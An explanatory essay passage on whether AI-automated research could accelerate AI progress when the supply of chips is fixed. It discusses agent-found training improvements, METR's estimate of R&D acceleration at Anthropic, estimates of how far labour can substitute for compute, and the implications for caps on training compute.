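AI systems have found useful improvements in very small experiments, and a few of these also improved larger models. Whether AI systems could keep finding such improvements with a fixed stock of chips depends on how far good research can replace computation. The main attempt to estimate this gave two opposite answers.

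### Gains that AI systems have already found

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives an AI agent one H100 chip and a program for training a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls, and then tries another. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, each run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and costs well under a dollar.

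An agent that tries hundreds of edits will keep some of them by luck. If several hundred useless edits changed the loss only by random noise, the best would typically look about three standard deviations better than average. A check on a larger model is therefore more informative than the agent's own scores. Karpathy reported that about 20 edits the agent had found with a 12-layer model also helped a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2 on eight H100s by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The larger run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over a hundred times as much as a five-minute run but only 1/25,000,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

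The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, also on eight H100s. Entrants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Notes* that it classified the human and AI contributions to these records, and that AI agents had begun to contribute. The contest also brought attention to the Muon optimiser, a human invention that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2, so a contest with tiny models can produce a method that works in very large ones.

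AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that writes and improves programs, contributed more directly to a frontier model. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that operation 23% faster. Like FlashAttention, the change affects speed but not what the model learns, so engineers can test it by timing the operation. It reduced training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. On a run the size of Grok 4's, a 1% saving is worth about $12 million at the prices used earlier. But a company would need about 70 savings of this size to halve its training time.

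These gains are real but modest, and two of the three examples start from small public programs. METR (2026) warned in July that agents may find good solutions to many "toy" problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that frontier companies use.

### Faster research at Anthropic

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal performance data, training compute figures and staff interviews. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with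 about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be important evidence about experiments, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers.

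The compute used for experiments could explain part of the speed-up even if the compute used for training does not. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them K times as much compute. Progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and labour accounts for 55% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's own share is about 44%.

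This calculation assumes Anthropic acts as a sensible company would, and doesn't draw on its accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, which would make the question much easier to settle.

Other estimates also imply that researchers' productivity has to rise much more than the pace of research. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that research and development would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent gives the same answer, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated that engineers working 1.6 times as fast sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20%.

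Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much higher requirement in three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.
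3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers may need to be about ten times as fast to keep up the pace.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure, but self-reports are weak evidence.

If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in what researchers can do has doubled the pace of progress at a company whose supply of chips was not fixed. The assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but it doesn't show how much of the speed-up would remain if research compute stopped growing.

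### How much more labour helps when chips are fixed

The critic of Josephson's essay quoted earlier has estimated the opposite case, in which the researchers remain but have five times less compute. Human-led research would go about 2 times slower, and fully automated research about 3.5 times slower.

The critic assumes that human researchers' progress is proportional to the square root of their research compute. With a fifth of the compute, progress would then slow by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. Survey answers collected for the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very fast AI progress, imply an exponent of 0.43, which gives a slowdown of 2.0 times.

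Automated research suffers more because the researchers themselves run on chips. Losing four fifths of the chips leaves a fifth as many AI researchers, though each remains as fast and as capable as before. Losing copies does less harm than losing speed, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work and have to wait for one another's results. The critic allows for this with a second exponent of 0.5:

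5^(0.5 × 0.5) × 5^0.5 = 1.5 × 2.2 = 3.3

The critic rounds this up to 3.5, expecting experiments to matter somewhat more once AI does the research.

The same exponents show what extra labour could achieve if compute for experiments stayed fixed.

| Increase in labour | Speed-up if researchers work faster | Speed-up from more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 3.2 |
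| 10,000 times | 100 | 10 |

By this estimate, adding copies speeds up research only a little, but more copies always help. The critic chose the exponents for moderate changes from current conditions, and the last row extrapolates far beyond that range. If some experiments are indispensable, the speedup in that row may be far too high.

### Can labour replace experiments?

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits output. Whitfill and Wu describe research effort F with a standard formula,

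F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ sets how much weight compute has. The next table applies the formula with γ = 0.5 to a company whose research compute never changes.

| Increase in labour | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

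If σ is 0.5, even a million times as much labour can't more than double research effort. The middle column uses the critic's assumption, without the penalty for parallel work.

An intelligence explosion needs more than a high σ. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where θ is a constant, φ describes how past improvements affect the difficulty of further ones, and λ is a penalty for working in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ is above 1. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so growth explodes only when φ alone is above 1. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

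They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company will use about 6 times (2^2.58) as much compute per employee if σ is 2.58, and the same amount per employee if σ is 0.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their money on it. Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

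But frontier runs were growing at the same time. If the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment close to frontier size becomes ten times as expensive. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation counts these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if staff could not replace them. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

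The second estimate is weaker than it looks, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that all four companies spent a third as much on research compute as on training every year, because The Information reported that OpenAI did so in 2024. Since research compute in their data is always a third of training compute, controlling for training compute in the second calculation leaves no variation in research compute. The result can only reflect how the number of employees changed with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong, because they effectively assume that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

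Even the ratio for 2024 is doubtful. The estimate given at the start, that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute spending that year, would mean that OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on those runs. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of training, since most experiments also train a model. We can't have much confidence in either value of σ until companies publish better figures.

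Whitfill and Wu's model also shows what small experiments can and can't do for an explosion. It defines the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × research compute/training compute

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. In the example given at the start, with experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. With research compute at a third of training compute, the company can then do the equivalent of about 333 frontier experiments instead of a third of one.

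This speeds up research enormously, but if x stays at 1,000, it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. With the same chips, the company can run 333 experiments this year and 333 next year, no matter how many AI researchers it has. If labour and experiments are complements, progress can keep accelerating only if x keeps rising, which means AI researchers have to keep learning more from smaller runs.

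### Where better judgement saves compute

An invented example shows how skilled researchers can save compute. Suppose AI researchers propose 10,000 ideas, of which 100 would help a frontier model. They test each idea using a ten-thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, so the first round takes as much compute as one frontier run. The test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. They then retest each idea that passed, using a hundredth of the compute of a frontier run.

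| | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Compute for both rounds, in frontier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 80 | 495 | 6.8 |
| Twice as many ideas | 160 | 990 | 13.5 |
| Better judgement (1% of bad ideas pass) | 80 | 99 | 2.8 |

Most of the original compute goes to retesting bad ideas. Testing twice as many ideas of the same quality takes twice as much compute, so extra ideas don't help a company whose chips are already busy. Researchers who design the first test better, or who recognise a suspicious result, can find the same 80 good ideas with less than half the compute. Labour therefore replaces compute mainly through better choices about what to test and how.

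Human researchers already find this the hard part. Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher quoted earlier, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that many people have long lists of ideas, but choosing which to pursue on imperfect evidence is very difficult. Trends from small runs don't always continue at larger scale. Douglas said that a team which works only at small scale may drift towards methods that don't scale, so teams have to keep doing large runs to check.

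It is unclear how large these runs need to be. One participant in an online discussion of compute bottlenecks guessed that companies usually test new methods with at least 1% of the final run's compute. For a model like Grok 4, such a test would take at least 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost more than $12 million, so a company could run only a few. Another participant replied that if small-scale results were such a poor guide to large-scale ones, today's methods would be useless for models a hundred times larger. But developers still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts after much larger increases in scale than that.

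The critic of Josephson's essay also argues that a gain that changes with scale is not a problem if it changes predictably, as Tilt's did in the first invented example. But the critic concedes that the methods companies now keep secret may be much less predictable than the famous ones. How much progress AI systems could make with small experiments would then depend on how many areas of research remain predictable enough.

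Training data may be one of those areas. Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could test many past improvements in pretraining data simply by training models on different data and comparing the results. The 12-fold gain from data described earlier is an example, though an agent would have to watch for filters that stop helping in larger models.

### When larger runs are themselves the source of progress

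A second limit would remain even if experiments were perfect, because a company with fixed chips can't make its training runs much larger and so can't get the bigger gains its existing methods would give at larger scale. In the Epoch AI essay discussed earlier, Ho argues that forecasts of a software intelligence explosion ignore this limit. In some models, progress depends only on research effort, and others add compute for experiments. As far as Ho knows, none includes larger training runs as a source of software progress, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up a few old inventions. A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), explicitly leaves out limits on both training compute and experiment compute.

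Most of these forecasts depend on a number called the *returns to software research*, r. If doubling the total research effort ever spent on software makes it 2^r times as efficient, then each further doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. By then the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r)/2

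Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the previous one, and if r is 0.75, each takes 26% more. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.

Tom Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is possible but accepts that this limit could prevent it. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, which he writes "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

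Ho also proposes a correction that would raise r. Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency has grown threefold a year, but his best guess is tenfold. That is 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so r should rise by the same factor if the estimate of past research effort stays the same. Applying both corrections would leave r almost unchanged. Neither is precise enough for us to rely on them cancelling out, but the near-cancellation explains why better data on past progress has not settled the debate.

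According to Josephson, Davidson had earlier argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier-sized experiments. Josephson replied that today's "mid-scale" experiments would have been huge a few years ago. If the supply of chips were fixed, these experiments would stop growing, and there is no historical period in which that happened.

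Ho describes several ways that automated researchers could get around the limit on training compute. They might find methods that already bring large gains at today's scale, even if these look unimpressive in small models, or a great many methods that help equally at every scale. Ho thinks both are probably hard, since people would otherwise have found more such methods. Automated researchers could also improve the data, including the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, and this may depend less on larger runs.

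That third way could become harder as AI improves. Developers now improve data quality largely by drawing on human experts and human-built software. Once AI systems are better than any expert, they will have to produce better examples themselves. Davidson expects this and related data problems to slow an explosion, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

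### Faster or slower progress at fixed compute

Scale-dependent gains are not necessarily bad news for automated research. James Tillman gives an argument in each direction in his notes for Forethought. The argument for slower progress is that past progress was slower than it seemed, once the growth in compute is excluded.

The argument for faster progress is that each range of compute may have its own useful methods. A method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 in a much larger run, where finding it would take less skill. If companies scaled up to runs of 10³² FLOP before automating their research, automated researchers might find many methods that nobody could have found at 10²⁷ FLOP. On this view, an explosion becomes more likely the later it starts, because more chips would be available.

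The second argument is more speculative. Tillman supports it partly with an analogy to the human brain, which is roughly a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate can. Nobody has measured how many useful methods become available at each new scale.

Scale dependence also matters for laws that limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, which would gradually make the cap ineffective. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would be as capable as a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research on algorithms.

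If much of the threefold improvement came from larger runs, a cap would also slow the improvement. With the 13-month doubling time that Forethought calculated for constant compute, after five years a run at the cap would be equivalent to only about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even this estimate may be too high, because most of the progress behind the 13-month figure came from the one-time switch to the Transformer. Tillman concludes that caps would work better than their supporters had assumed, and that there would be less need to restrict research.

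The reverse applies to plans that allow larger runs but try to hold back better algorithms. AI 2040, another scenario, proposes raising the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Tillman expects algorithmic progress to be difficult to slow under this plan, because larger runs would make good methods more obvious and make new ones possible.

A cap on the compute used in any single run would still allow many small experiments. With ten times the compute of Grok 4's training run, a company could do 5,000 separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, or five million of 10²¹ FLOP. Automated researchers could use these runs to look for methods that work below the cap, including better data and faster programs. In an analysis of Anthropic, Tadepalli instead favours limits on total research compute, which would restrict small experiments as well as large ones.
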